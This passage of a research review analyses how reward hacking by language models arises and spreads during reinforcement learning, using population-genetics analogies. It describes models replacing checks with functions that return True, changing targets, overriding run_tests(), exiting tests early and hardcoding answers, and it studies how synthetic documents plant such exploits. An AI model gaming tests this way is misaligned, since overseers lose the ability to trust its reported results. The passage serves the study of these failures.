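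For example, on the puzzle with a target of 57, the 7B model failed to find a solution, wrote that an exhaustive search had failed and replaced the check with a function that returns True. The 3B model tried three expressions, wrote that the problem might contain an error and settled for 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. It then entered 175, the value of this expression, in solution.py as the target.

The 7B model used the hack o4-mini had demonstrated. The 3B model's hack looks more like an extension of ordinary mistakes, since a model rewriting a file that contains the target might well enter the value it actually reached. So changed targets were plausibly more common than disabled checks in the 3B model's starting policy, but confirming this would require the starting frequencies.

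Disabling the check is also the more dependable exploit, because a function that returns True accepts anything. A changed target earns the reward only if the model evaluates its expression correctly and uses every number once. The 3B model still ended up changing the target, probably because it sampled disabled checks too rarely, or not at all, for training to reinforce them.

The two models differ in size as well as in training, so we can't tell from this comparison alone whether the demonstrations determined the outcome. Damani and colleagues tested a missing case by training the same 3B model after fine-tuning it on contaminated demonstrations, and it learned to disable the test.

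| Model | Starting policy | Exploit that took over | Hack rate after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | As released | Changed target | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Fine-tuned, 10% hacks (Damani and colleagues) | Disabled test | over 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | As released | None | near zero |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned, 1.2% hacks | Disabled test | 85.0% |

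Damani and colleagues measured hacking as the gap between the pass rate on the model's own test.py and the pass rate on the original. This measure misses hacks that change the target in solution.py, because the original test would read the new target from that file and accept it. The omission matters little here because the gap was above 96%, so changed targets can have earned the reward in at most 4% of rollouts.

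The four runs are good evidence that the starting policy determines which of several exploits the model learns. The fine-tuning data replaced one exploit with another in the 3B model and added one to a 7B model that had not hacked without that data. The two groups used different training settings, including 1,024 rollouts per step in Damani and colleagues' runs, so a single experiment that varied only the demonstrations would be stronger evidence.

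### Changing the penalty and the reward

Damani and colleagues also tried to keep the model near its fine-tuned starting policy with a KL penalty, but hacking stayed above 96% at penalty strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. They argue that the penalty works token by token, while a hack is a property of the whole response and can reuse many ordinary tokens.

The penalty may have failed simply because it was too weak. In the two-type model, an exploit can take over if its starting odds exceed exp(−D/b), where D is its reward advantage and b is the strength of the penalty. The language model solved about 20% of the puzzles before reinforcement learning, so D is about 0.8. With b = 0.01, the threshold is around 10^-35, far below the odds of any exploit that appears in a fine-tuning set. Stopping an exploit that starts at 1% would take a penalty of about 0.17, 17 times the strongest one tested.

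Changing the reward worked far better. Damani and colleagues trained a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the policy's responses from the demonstrations, and multiplied the proxy reward by its estimated probability that a response was a demonstration. The hack rate rose briefly around step 30, then fell, ending at 1%. They suggest that the discriminator learned to recognize hacks once these became common. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant loses its advantage as it spreads. The method depends on mostly honest demonstrations, and 90% of these were honest.

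### Hardcoding on HumanEval

Khalifa and colleagues then tested their models on HumanEval, a set of problems whose solutions are short Python functions. They showed the models at most three tests per problem, hid the others and had a language model judge which solutions were hacks. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, about 40% of Qwen3-8B's solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, compared with 12–17% for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The judge's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial, so small differences between models are unreliable.

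The hacks differed from the Countdown exploit. Asked for a function that sums squares, Qwen3-8B wrote one that returned 6 for the list [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 for everything else. Training on one exploit had apparently made a different one more likely. Llama-3.1-8B never took up hacking on Countdown, yet after fine-tuning alone, hacks made up 56% of its HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, up from none. That share may be based on a small number of solutions, but it suggests that the demonstrations affected Llama even though reinforcement learning on Countdown didn't amplify the effect.

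### Contamination as migration

Besides standing variation and new mutation, a population can gain adaptive variants through migration from another population. For example, pollen carries herbicide resistance into unsprayed blackgrass fields. In *Soft Sweeps III*, Pennings and Hermisson show that their results for recurrent mutation also apply to recurrent migration at the selected site, with the number of migrants per generation replacing the mutation rate. Migration can also bring in many copies of a variant at once. *The Columbian Exchange as a source of adaptive introgression in human populations* explains that extensive interbreeding between previously separate populations can introduce variants at intermediate to high frequencies, much faster than mutation could.

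Fine-tuning on the o4-mini traces resembles a single episode of migration. The hacks arose in one model and entered another before selection began, so they were standing variation for the reinforcement-learning run. Repeatedly adding a teacher's outputs during training, or fine-tuning each new model on the previous one's rollouts, would more closely resemble recurrent migration.

A migrant variant can arrive without establishing itself. *A Few Stickleback Suffice for the Transport of Alleles to New Lakes* models small marine fish that colonize freshwater lakes, with 400 genomes founding each lake. A useful allele carried by more than one in 400 ocean genomes will probably arrive. But a typical copy has only about a 1 in 20 chance of establishing, so the colonists need to carry roughly 20 copies. Fine-tuning also seems to have a minimum. Clarke and colleagues needed a certain number of poisoned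 examples before any trait appeared, regardless of how many clean ones they added. The reason is different, because lakes lose alleles by chance, whereas the poisoned examples have to shift the student's weights enough to make the behaviour likely.

*Phylogenomics Reveals Three Sources of Adaptive Variation during a Rapid Radiation* uses the surrounding DNA to distinguish variants that came from another species from old variants inherited from the common ancestor. A variant from another species should sit in a block of DNA that shares its foreign ancestry, including changes that have no effect on the protein. The 7B model's hack similarly appeared alongside other features. Its reasoning had headings such as "Exploring Combinations for Target", as in a reasoning summary, while the 3B model's had no such headings. This is weak evidence that the hack came from the teacher, because fine-tuning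 also gives honest responses the teacher's style. An unusual comment or phrase that occurs only in the teacher's hacks would be a better marker.

The comparison with a migrating allele is imperfect. The allele is a copy of one DNA sequence, and its arrival doesn't create other resistance alleles. The HumanEval results suggest that demonstrations of one hack can raise the probability of others that the data never contained, and a model can learn an exploit from text that only describes it. Distillation can also remove variants. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which a teacher scores responses that the student samples. In one setting, the teacher gave high scores to defective responses that were rare in the starting student, and training amplified them until performance collapsed. The collapse never occurred when the student first went through a warm-up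 stage.

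## Synthetic documents and prompts: exploits added as knowledge

The Countdown demonstrations contained finished hacks, but a model can also learn about an exploit from a description, without seeing an example. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model that learns to hack coding tasks also becomes misaligned in other ways. To get a model that hacks, Anthropic in one variant trained a pretrained model further on synthetic documents describing certain exploits, then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production training. In the prompted variant, the system prompt described the exploits instead.

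In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to find hacks at all with neither documents nor prompts. Their account is second-hand and gives no figures, but they thank two of the Anthropic paper's authors for conversations. The documents also simulate the accidental inclusion of text about reward hacking in pretraining data. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) argue that this could easily happen, and may already have happened, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication from the UK AI Security Institute.

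### Three ways past a Python test

The Anthropic study and its replication used the same three exploits. All of them target pytest, a program that runs a Python solution and checks whether each result equals the expected one.

- An always-equal object is a return value with its own rule for equality, under which every comparison comes out true.
- An early exit ends the whole test process with the code for success before any check has run.
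- A patched test report relies on an extra configuration file, which pytest loads automatically and which relabels failed tests as passed.

A model is unlikely to produce any of these exploits by making a mistake in an honest solution, though it might change the target in Countdown that way. Each exploit also works on almost any task, so its selective advantage is close to the maximum on problems the model can't solve. Such an exploit may be very rare at first and still spread quickly once the policy samples it, so the outcome of training may depend heavily on where the first copies come from.

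### Knowledge, ability and unprompted sampling

A model may know that an exploit exists and be able to write code that carries it out, yet almost never use it unprompted. The starting frequency measures only unprompted use. It equals the share of rollouts that attempt the exploit multiplied by the share of attempts that work. Knowledge and ability can raise this frequency.

Golechha and colleagues tested separately whether models could describe the exploits and whether they used them unprompted. After training on about 70,000 synthetic documents, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. On coding tasks with hackable tests and no description of the exploits, however, the trained models hacked extremely rarely, and the original models never did.

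EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar gap between the exploits a model can use and those it samples unprompted. Qwen models fine-tuned on one set of exploits became significantly better at using other exploits, but only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack.

A model can also attempt an exploit and fail. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, gave Anthropic models simple Python problems along with the grading code, which contained a flaw and comments pointing it out. They had trained some of the models on synthetic documents that claimed Claude often reward hacks but contained no demonstrations. After brief training on answer format, these models tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of responses and succeeded in 0.03%. Models not trained on the documents tried in 0.02% of responses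 and never succeeded.

Only a successful overwrite can earn the reward, so the relevant starting frequency is 0.03%. At that rate, the unchanged policy would produce about 10 successes in a run of 32,000 rollouts, enough to count as standing variation. Every model learned of the flaw from the prompt, so the documents probably mainly affected how inclined the models were to exploit it.

### Hack rates in the open replication

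Golechha and colleagues trained the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) on programming-contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every rollout earns the same reward and sets separate limits on how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability.

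In the prompted runs, the system prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did. A configuration error also produced runs that combined documents and prompts, in which all four models learned to hack.

In the runs with documents alone, Golechha and colleagues had to sample more rollouts per prompt and loosen the upper limit on updates before the models learned to hack. Both changes favour rare responses. For example, a lone success in a larger group gets a larger standardized advantage. This suggests that the exploits started out rarer with documents than with a description in the prompt. Because the training settings differed, the two sets of runs can't show which method leads to hacking earlier.

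The starting frequency of hacking has to be measured on the training prompts themselves, because how models rank under one prompt may not hold under another. When the prompt described the exploits, the synthetic documents made GPT-OSS hack more often before any reinforcement learning but generally had no such effect on Olmo. Without the description, Olmo learned to hack during reinforcement learning and GPT-OSS didn't.

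GPT-OSS also doesn't need documents to hack. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, without documents or descriptions, and both found their first hacks fairly easily, including early exits and always-equal objects. But the tasks were much more varied and often allowed the model to overwrite tests or read the expected answers. The researchers also ordered the tasks to encourage exploration. With more ways to cheat, the total starting frequency of hacking is higher, even if each exploit is as rare as before.

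In the prompted runs on Olmo 32B, which used KL penalties from 0 to 0.1, lower penalties led to hacking sooner and more consistently. With a reward gap of 1, even the strongest penalty would block only exploits that initially appear in fewer than about one in 22,000 samples, and an exploit described in the prompt is probably more common than that. The runs with documents alone had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether a penalty would have stopped the rarer exploits.

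In a pair of runs with Olmo 7B, a penalty of 0.02 left the hack rate about the same, but the model more often wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. This fits Damani and colleagues' argument that a hack can reuse many ordinary tokens and so incur little penalty.

Hack rates didn't always rise smoothly to a plateau. In one long run on easier problems, Olmo 32B learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this, and none of the simple growth laws predicts it.

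### Documents without training, and training without documents

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* provides the best evidence that a shortage of exploits can limit hacking. After training on about 47,000 documents, all four of its models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. For two of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, the researchers also trained versions with only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. Both kinds of version rarely passed even the hackable tests, so the researchers had to sample extra attempts to collect enough passing solutions.

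They then showed these solutions to 14 other models as examples for new tasks. None of the 14 hacked when the examples came from versions trained only with reinforcement learning, but a few did, in up to 2.1% of their submissions, when the examples came from versions trained only on the documents. Some of those examples therefore probably contained exploits, as one would expect if the documents had introduced the exploits at a low rate.

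A small evaluation would easily miss such a change. Suppose that documents raise an exploit's frequency from one in a million rollouts to one in ten thousand. A test with one response to each of the study's 163 held-out problems would still have a 98% chance of missing it. But in a run of 32,000 rollouts, the expected number of occurrences would rise from 0.03 to 3.2, so the exploit would go from effectively new to borderline standing variation.

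### Permission and prohibition

Prompts can change how often a model samples an exploit without changing what it knows. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy*, every prompted run had the same description of the exploits, followed by one of several instructions ranging from a request to hack to a prohibition. Prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it modestly but didn't prevent it. Golechha and colleagues found the same order of onset on Olmo 7B, where hacking began earliest with requests to hack and latest with prohibitions.

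Prime Intellect's ban on metals instead sped up the rise of "silver", perhaps because it introduced an idea that was missing from the other prompts. The coding prompts described the exploits in every condition, so prohibiting them added no such hint.

Documents can also convey approval of reward hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then ran reinforcement learning on this model and the original, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions rarely passed. The prompts described the exploits to both models. The model trained on the documents learned to hack sooner and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps.

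Jose and Stastny attribute the faster start to both the facts and the approval in the documents. The approval may well have mattered more, because the prompt already supplied the facts, but the documents could also have made the model better at carrying out the exploits. Using documents that describe the exploits neutrally would separate the two effects.

Models can also learn to hack from documents that disapprove of the exploits. The documents in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* described the exploits as misaligned behaviour, and all four models still learned to hack. Hu and colleagues did reduce hacking, but with documents claiming that Claude never hacks. On tasks that invited milder hacks, such as exaggerating in a product review, these documents lowered Claude Haiku's hacking rate from 4.1% to 2.9%, while documents claiming that Claude often hacks raised it to 7.2%. Statements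 about what the model itself does may affect sampling more directly than statements about whether an exploit is wrong.

| Change | Knowledge | Ability | Unprompted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing exploits (Golechha and colleagues) | Raised, measured by mentions | Not measured separately | Raised from zero to a very low rate, measured before training |
| Exploits described in the prompt (Golechha and colleagues) | Supplied directly | Probably raised, not measured separately | Probably raised, inferred from hacking during training |
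| Permission or prohibition added to the same description | Unchanged | Probably unchanged | Changed, inferred from the time of onset |
| Documents about Claude's habits (Hu and colleagues) | Flaw already in the prompt | Measured only through successful attempts | Raised, measured before training on hackable tasks |
| Approving documents added to prompt hints (Jose and Stastny) | Mostly in the prompt already | Not measured separately | Probably raised, inferred from earlier onset |

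### Which described exploit takes over

Models can favor one exploit even when several are described equally. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* generated its documents from seven statements about reward hacking, with the same number of documents planned for each. Always-equal objects, early exits and patched reports each had one statement. After reinforcement learning, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mainly used early exits, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly used patched reports. When the system prompt described the exploits instead, all the models mainly used early exits.

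An early exit takes only one short line, so a model that has just read about it can probably carry it out more reliably than the other exploits. That would explain its success in the prompted runs, but not why Qwen preferred patched reports after reading the documents. That preference may reflect what Qwen had learned about test configuration before the experiment. Counting how often the starting policies use each exploit would show whether the one that later dominated was already the most common.

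Sometimes the model learns an exploit that the documents didn't emphasize. The informal *research note on negated reward hacking* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on documents about always-equal objects, early exits and patched reports. During reinforcement learning, the model mostly hardcoded the test answers in a lookup table. Results were similar when each document began and ended with a warning that its contents were false. In the two runs without documents, the model didn't learn to hack.

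The documents may have made hacking in general more likely, including simpler hacks than those they described. But the runs without documents spent most of their steps learning the answer format and how to keep the reasoning short, so the documents may have helped partly by changing how well the model followed instructions. Two runs per condition are also too few to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

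### From synthetic documents to ordinary pretraining

These experiments show that a lack of exploits can prevent hacking and that text alone can supply them. They provide much less evidence about how ordinary web text affects a model. Golechha and colleagues trained on roughly 150 million tokens of documents that were all about reward hacking. Jose and Stastny mixed theirs with an equal share of ordinary text, but they point out that full pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The models also saw a few facts repeated in thousands of forms shortly before reinforcement learning. Public text about the same exploits is presumably far more diluted, and a model may see it much earlier.

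Later training can also hide the effect. When Hu and colleagues applied more realistic post-training, attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or to within the margin of error. But an exploit too rare to detect in such an evaluation could still appear many times in a large training run.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models to be helpful, after which all of them showed very little reward-seeking reasoning. They then trained the models on toy tasks that rewarded hacking. Models previously trained on the documents claiming that Claude often hacks showed substantially more reward-seeking reasoning than the others after this training. Documents used in earlier training can thus affect what reinforcement learning brings out, even if the starting policies look much the same.

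Yudelson and Ivanov's models found early exits and objects that compare as equal to anything without any added documents. The knowledge must have come from their original training, though not necessarily from text about reward hacking. Ordinary programming manuals explain how to end a process, define equality for an object and configure a test report.

Olmo 3 would be a good model for testing the effect of ordinary text because its training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. Researchers could estimate how much of the data describes these exploits, then continue training from the same checkpoint with that text included, removed or replaced by general programming manuals. Sampling each resulting model on the reinforcement-learning prompts before reinforcement learning begins would show how much each kind of text contributes to the exploits' starting frequency.

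## Test overwriting on LeetCode: one exploit under many training recipes

Reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit that nobody deliberately added to the model. Several groups have trained small released models on programming problems whose grading code shares a flaw. The models learned to exploit it without being given any documents, demonstrations or hints about cheating. One group ran the training 325 times across 33 recipes, so this exploit provides the best evidence of how much an exploit's starting frequency determines its time to takeover.

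### A function the prompt names but doesn't show

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) uses medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. One problem asks for the median of two sorted lists. The prompt states that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()" but doesn't show that function, which contains the real tests. If the response also defines run_tests(), the new definition replaces the original. A solution that returns 0 for every pair of lists can therefore pass if the response includes a run_tests() that does nothing.

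Code that compiles earns 0.5, and passing whichever version of run_tests() is in effect earns another 3. Code that compiles has five possible outcomes.

| Model's own run_tests() | Solution on the real tests | Reward | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | 3.5 | Correct |
| None | Fails | 0.5 | Incorrect |
| Solution passes it | Passes | 3.5 | Correct, with attempted hack |
| Solution passes it | Fails | 3.5 | Hack |
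| Solution fails it | Either | 0.5 | Attempted hack |

A model that writes an honest test can lose reward, because even a correct solution fails the test if the model works out an expected answer wrongly.

### From 0.09% of responses to most of them

The model was Qwen3-4B, a post-trained model with four billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, it hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each contains 51,200 rollouts, so we would expect the unchanged policy to hack or attempt to hack about 46 times, starting within the first few steps. The exploit is therefore standing variation by the definition used here.

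The frequency is uncertain, however, and may come from a single response. *Steering RL Training* evaluated models on 113 test problems with ten samples each, and one response in 1,130 is 0.09%. If the frequency does come from one response, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002% to 0.5%, or from about 1 to 250 expected occurrences in a run. The evaluation also replaced run_tests with other function names, so the rate on the training prompts could differ.

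In every run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in about 79% of test responses and wrote their own tests alongside a correct solution in another 14%. Models trained without the loophole hacked in about 0% of responses, so training on LeetCode problems doesn't produce the behaviour by itself.

In the later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each condition with ten random seeds for 400 steps. The model learned to hack in all ten runs on the standard problems, but in only six of ten on an easier set. On the easier problems, the seed alone could therefore decide whether the model learned to hack. The seed also sets the order of the training problems, so the differences between runs don't come only from chance in sampling.

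### Ordinary self-written tests as a precursor

Programmers routinely write tests for their own code, and a model that has learned this habit might write a run_tests() function even if it has no tendency to cheat. The exploit could then develop from this harmless behaviour.

This seems to have happened in two other models. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with almost the same problems and rewards. They chose these models because both were released before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became standard, so earlier training of that kind is an unlikely source of the exploit. From the first step, the models rewrote the test function in a large fraction of rollouts. Most of these rewrites used real assertions, which the model's own solutions failed, so they received little reward. Between about steps 10 and 25,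 the models wrote fewer tests and more ordinary solutions. Test rewriting then returned, with print statements that can't fail in place of the assertions. The same sequence appeared with five seeds for each model.

Wu and Tang suggest that attempting honest solutions in the middle phase indirectly taught the models what would pass. More simply, the starting policy may already have written a few tests that only print, and these would have become more common unnoticed while the failing assertions declined. Counting print-only tests among the 2,560 rollouts in the first ten steps would show whether the successful version of the exploit was present from the start.

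Qwen3-4B rarely wrote its own tests of any kind before training, if the 0.09% figure is roughly right. But some of its later hacks look like unfinished code rather than deliberate cheating. According to Wong and colleagues, 37% of the hacks in runs without a monitor came with a remark about the test function, for example that it was optional or only a skeleton. A model that writes an empty stub because the prompt mentions a function earns the same reward as one that deliberately disables the tests.

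*Steering RL Training* tried to reduce misunderstanding with a prompt explaining that run_tests() checks the solution with assertions and raises an error if any test fails. Hacking still emerged but reached only about 21%. This fits the idea that some of the original hacks began as stubs, although this result comes from a single run.

Harmless self-written tests can also help the exploit spread during training. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to exclude every successful hack from the updates, but hacking still became dominant in four of ten runs. The filter kept failed attempts and correct solutions with self-written tests, and both became more common.

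Part of the reason may be a selection effect. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems and sometimes adds an empty run_tests(). Dropping the hacks removes every wrong solution that contains the empty function. All the remaining responses with the function therefore earn the full reward, compared with 20% of those without it. Training on the remaining rollouts favours writing the function, even though it doesn't help solve the problem.

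### Fewer correct solutions, earlier takeover

Wu and Tang tested how competition from honest solutions affects hacking. They capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10, and kept the problems and starting policy the same. Lower caps made the successful form of hacking emerge earlier in both models. The starting frequency was the same under every cap, so it can't explain the difference.

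When Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking.

Wong and colleagues compared a standard set of problems, of which Qwen3-4B initially solved 20%, with an easier set, of which it initially solved 49%. Hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier set. If it began after 80 to 100 steps on the standard set, as in the earlier experiments, it took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long to begin on the easier set. The growth formula for GRPO with honest competition predicts about twice as long, which is close given that the formula ignores improvement during training.

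The agreement may be partly a coincidence. Wong and colleagues date the start of hacking to the step at which hacks outnumber correct solutions. Easier problems yield more correct solutions, so hacks must reach a larger share of the rollouts to outnumber them. That would delay the recorded onset even if hacking grew equally fast on both sets.

### 325 runs and a stricter onset

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B in 325 runs, varying the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per prompt, the learning rate and other settings. They collected more than 19.3 million rollouts. Most runs used the run_tests() loophole, but 20 used a different one that rewards code for passing only the examples in the prompt.

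They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, regardless of how many are correct. Wong, Engels and Nanda instead compare hacks with correct solutions, a threshold that is usually easier to reach. About 35% of attempts were correct when hacking broke out in their runs, so hacks could outnumber correct solutions at little more than a third of the rollouts.

The main finding is that a policy with a higher initial hack rate can take substantially longer to reach onset than one that initially hacks very little, so the initial rate alone isn't enough to rank policies by how soon they will reach onset.

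This doesn't refute the growth laws, which predict that a rarer exploit takes longer if everything else is equal. Policies with different hack rates may also differ in how many problems they solve and how easily a hack learned on one problem spreads to others. The runs start from models of only two sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of starting frequency as the planted keywords did.

The definition of a hack could also contribute. Deng and colleagues count a response as a hack if its run_tests() is "harmful", which includes any test function strictly weaker than the full set of real tests. LeetCode problems typically have dozens of tests, so an honest function with three correct checks could qualify. If the solution fails both sets of tests, the response still counts as an attempted hack but earns no reward for correctness. A policy that often writes such tests would have a high initial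 hack rate but few rewarded hacks for training to reinforce. Phi-4-mini and Llama began much like this, writing many tests that earned no reward.

### Most prompts never produce a hack before takeover

An average hack rate doesn't show how little training each problem gets. The environment has 992 training problems, and each step uses 16 of them with 16 rollouts each. In 100 steps, a problem comes up 1.6 times on average, for about 26 rollouts. If the unchanged policy hacks in 0.09% of rollouts, it would produce no hacks on about 98% of the problems in that time.

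Yet hacking took over within about 100 steps. The model can't have discovered the exploit separately on each problem, so most of the takeover must have come from transfer, in which an update that reinforces hacking on one problem makes it more likely on others. Transfer makes sense here because the same empty run_tests() works on every problem.

### How SimHack works

SimHack, the simulator Deng and colleagues built from their runs, models this transfer directly. It tracks how often the language model would solve, hack or otherwise fail each problem, without running it or changing its weights. A simulated run works as follows.

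1. Before training, the researchers sample the starting policy 1,024 times on each problem with the run_tests() loophole and record the shares of correct solutions, hacks and other responses. They convert these into two scores, ln(correct/other) and ln(hack/other). If a behaviour never appears in the sample, they assign it a small positive probability, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.
2. At each step, the simulator takes the problems that the training recipe schedules and randomly draws the outcome of each rollout from that problem's three probabilities. The counts therefore follow a multinomial distribution, like repeated rolls of a weighted three-sided die.
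3. It standardizes the rewards within each group, as GRPO does.
4. It combines these values into a signal for the whole step. Learned weights determine how strongly a correct solution or a hack on each problem contributes.
5. It uses the signal to update the scores of every problem, including those that didn't appear in the step, and converts the scores back into probabilities with the softmax function.

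In the last step, each score has an offset u, which is the total change since training began and starts at zero. Leaving out a smoothing term that averages over recent steps, the update is

change in u = r × (m × u + c),

where r follows the learning rate, and m and c depend on the signal and on the problem receiving the update. The multiplicative part, m × u, strengthens or weakens a change that has already begun. It has no effect while u is zero, so the additive part, c, has to start the process. A hack on one problem can thereby make hacking more likely on a problem where the model has never hacked.

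Suppose the model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and hacks it in one of every 10,000. The hack score is then ln(0.0001/0.7999), or about −9. If transfer from other problems adds 0.1 to the score at every step, hacks become as common as other failures after about 90 steps. With a starting frequency of 1%, this would take about 44 steps. A hundredfold difference in starting frequency on that problem only roughly doubles the number of steps, because the additions don't depend on sampling a hack on that problem. But some problem must produce the first hacks, so the policy's overall hack frequency matters most at the beginning.

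The researchers fit the weights to the behaviour recorded in real training runs, which they call reference runs. They can then change the recipe and simulate a new run many times to get a distribution of onset steps.

### Predicting a larger model's onset

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and predicted the onset for Qwen3-4B under eight recipes. To judge the simulator, they trained the larger model ten times with each recipe, split those ten runs at random into two groups of five, and used the median onset of one group as the target. They then compared how closely the median of 100 simulated runs and the median of the other five real runs matched that target. They repeated the split 100 times.

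| Training recipe | Average error, SimHack | Average error, five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems with most initial hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems with most initial hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
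| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The right-hand column shows how much identical recipes can vary: even the median of five runs missed the median of another five by nearly a quarter on average. SimHack was also better at ranking the recipes by onset, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the real runs. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.)

But the comparison makes the simulator look better than it is. When one small, noisy group of real runs is used to predict another, chance affects both the prediction and the target. If the errors are roughly normal and two groups of five runs differ by 23.5%, even a perfect forecast of the long-run median would miss the median of five runs by about 17%. The simulator's error of 11.3% is therefore about as low as this test could show, and it partly reflects luck.

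The zero errors for the lower learning rate probably mean that no real or simulated run reached onset before training ended, since Deng and colleagues then record the final step as the onset. That learning rate was less than half the usual one, so the growth laws would predict a wait more than twice as long, which could easily exceed the length of the run. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

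A developer who wants to stop training before hacking spreads needs to predict early onsets rather than typical ones. Deng and colleagues therefore predicted the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. For this step, SimHack's predictions were hardly better than those from five real runs, with an average loss of 0.079 compared with 0.083.

SimHack takes much less compute than repeated training. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. Measuring the starting frequencies requires additional compute for about a million rollouts (1,024 samples on each of 992 problems), roughly as many as in 20 training runs of the larger model. These rollouts need no weight updates, though, and one set works for every recipe that starts from the same policy.

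### Delaying onset by reordering the problems

A curriculum is the order in which a model trains on its problems. Deng and colleagues designed several curricula by hand to delay hacking, used SimHack to select the four most promising, and then ran real training with them. Hacking onset came 96.6% later on average than with four simpler curricula: random order, easiest problems first, and problems with the most hacking first or last. Before onset, the selected curricula also had a 4.7% higher rate, in relative terms, of correct solutions that didn't involve hacking.

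The result shows that changing only the order of the same problems can nearly double the latent period. The simulator's contribution to this gain is less clear, because hand-designed curricula that SimHack ranked poorly might also have delayed onset. Training with a few of those curricula would show how much SimHack's selection added.

Hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the difficult problems together near the end, where few honest solutions compete with hacks. This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems delay hacking, because they replaced difficult problems with easier ones, whereas an easy-first curriculum keeps the difficult problems and groups them together.

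The measure of onset may account for part of this effect. The hack rate at each step covers only that step's problems. If the model hacks more on problems it can't solve, a batch of only hard problems can cross the 50% threshold while the rate over all problems is still well below it. Evaluating each policy on the same fixed set of problems would remove this bias.

### More rollouts per prompt

Deng and colleagues also found that hacking began earlier when they used more rollouts per prompt, up to 64. They attribute this to a better chance of finding a rare exploit. If 0.09% of rollouts contain a hack, a group of 16 has at least one 1.4% of the time, and a group of 64 has at least one 5.6% of the time.

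For problems the model never solves honestly, the growth formula for lone successes suggests that going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt would cut the growth time in steps by about half. Each step uses four times as many rollouts, so the policy would still generate about twice as many before hacking begins. A model trained with more rollouts per prompt can therefore start hacking at an earlier step but after more total rollouts.

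On problems the model often solves, more rollouts should have less effect. The groups for these problems already contain rewarded responses, so the advantage of an additional hack hardly depends on group size.

### Why rare hardcoding beat common faulty solutions

The second loophole in the runs by Deng and colleagues shows that the most common way to earn an undeserved reward is not always the one that spreads. The prompt asks for "the most minimalist" code that passes the examples shown, and passing them earns the full reward. Among the responses that passed only the examples, honest but faulty solutions were relatively common at first and clear hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate.

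Counting only successful responses makes faulty solutions seem better rewarded than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of rollouts attempt a real algorithm and get it wrong, and a sixth of these (5% of all rollouts) happen to pass the examples. If another 0.5% hardcode the examples and always pass, faulty solutions outnumber hardcoded ones ten to one among the undeserved successes. But faulty solutions earn the full reward only a sixth of the time, so hardcoding has a much larger advantage. Hardcoding should have a larger advantage wherever faulty solutions pass only by luck.

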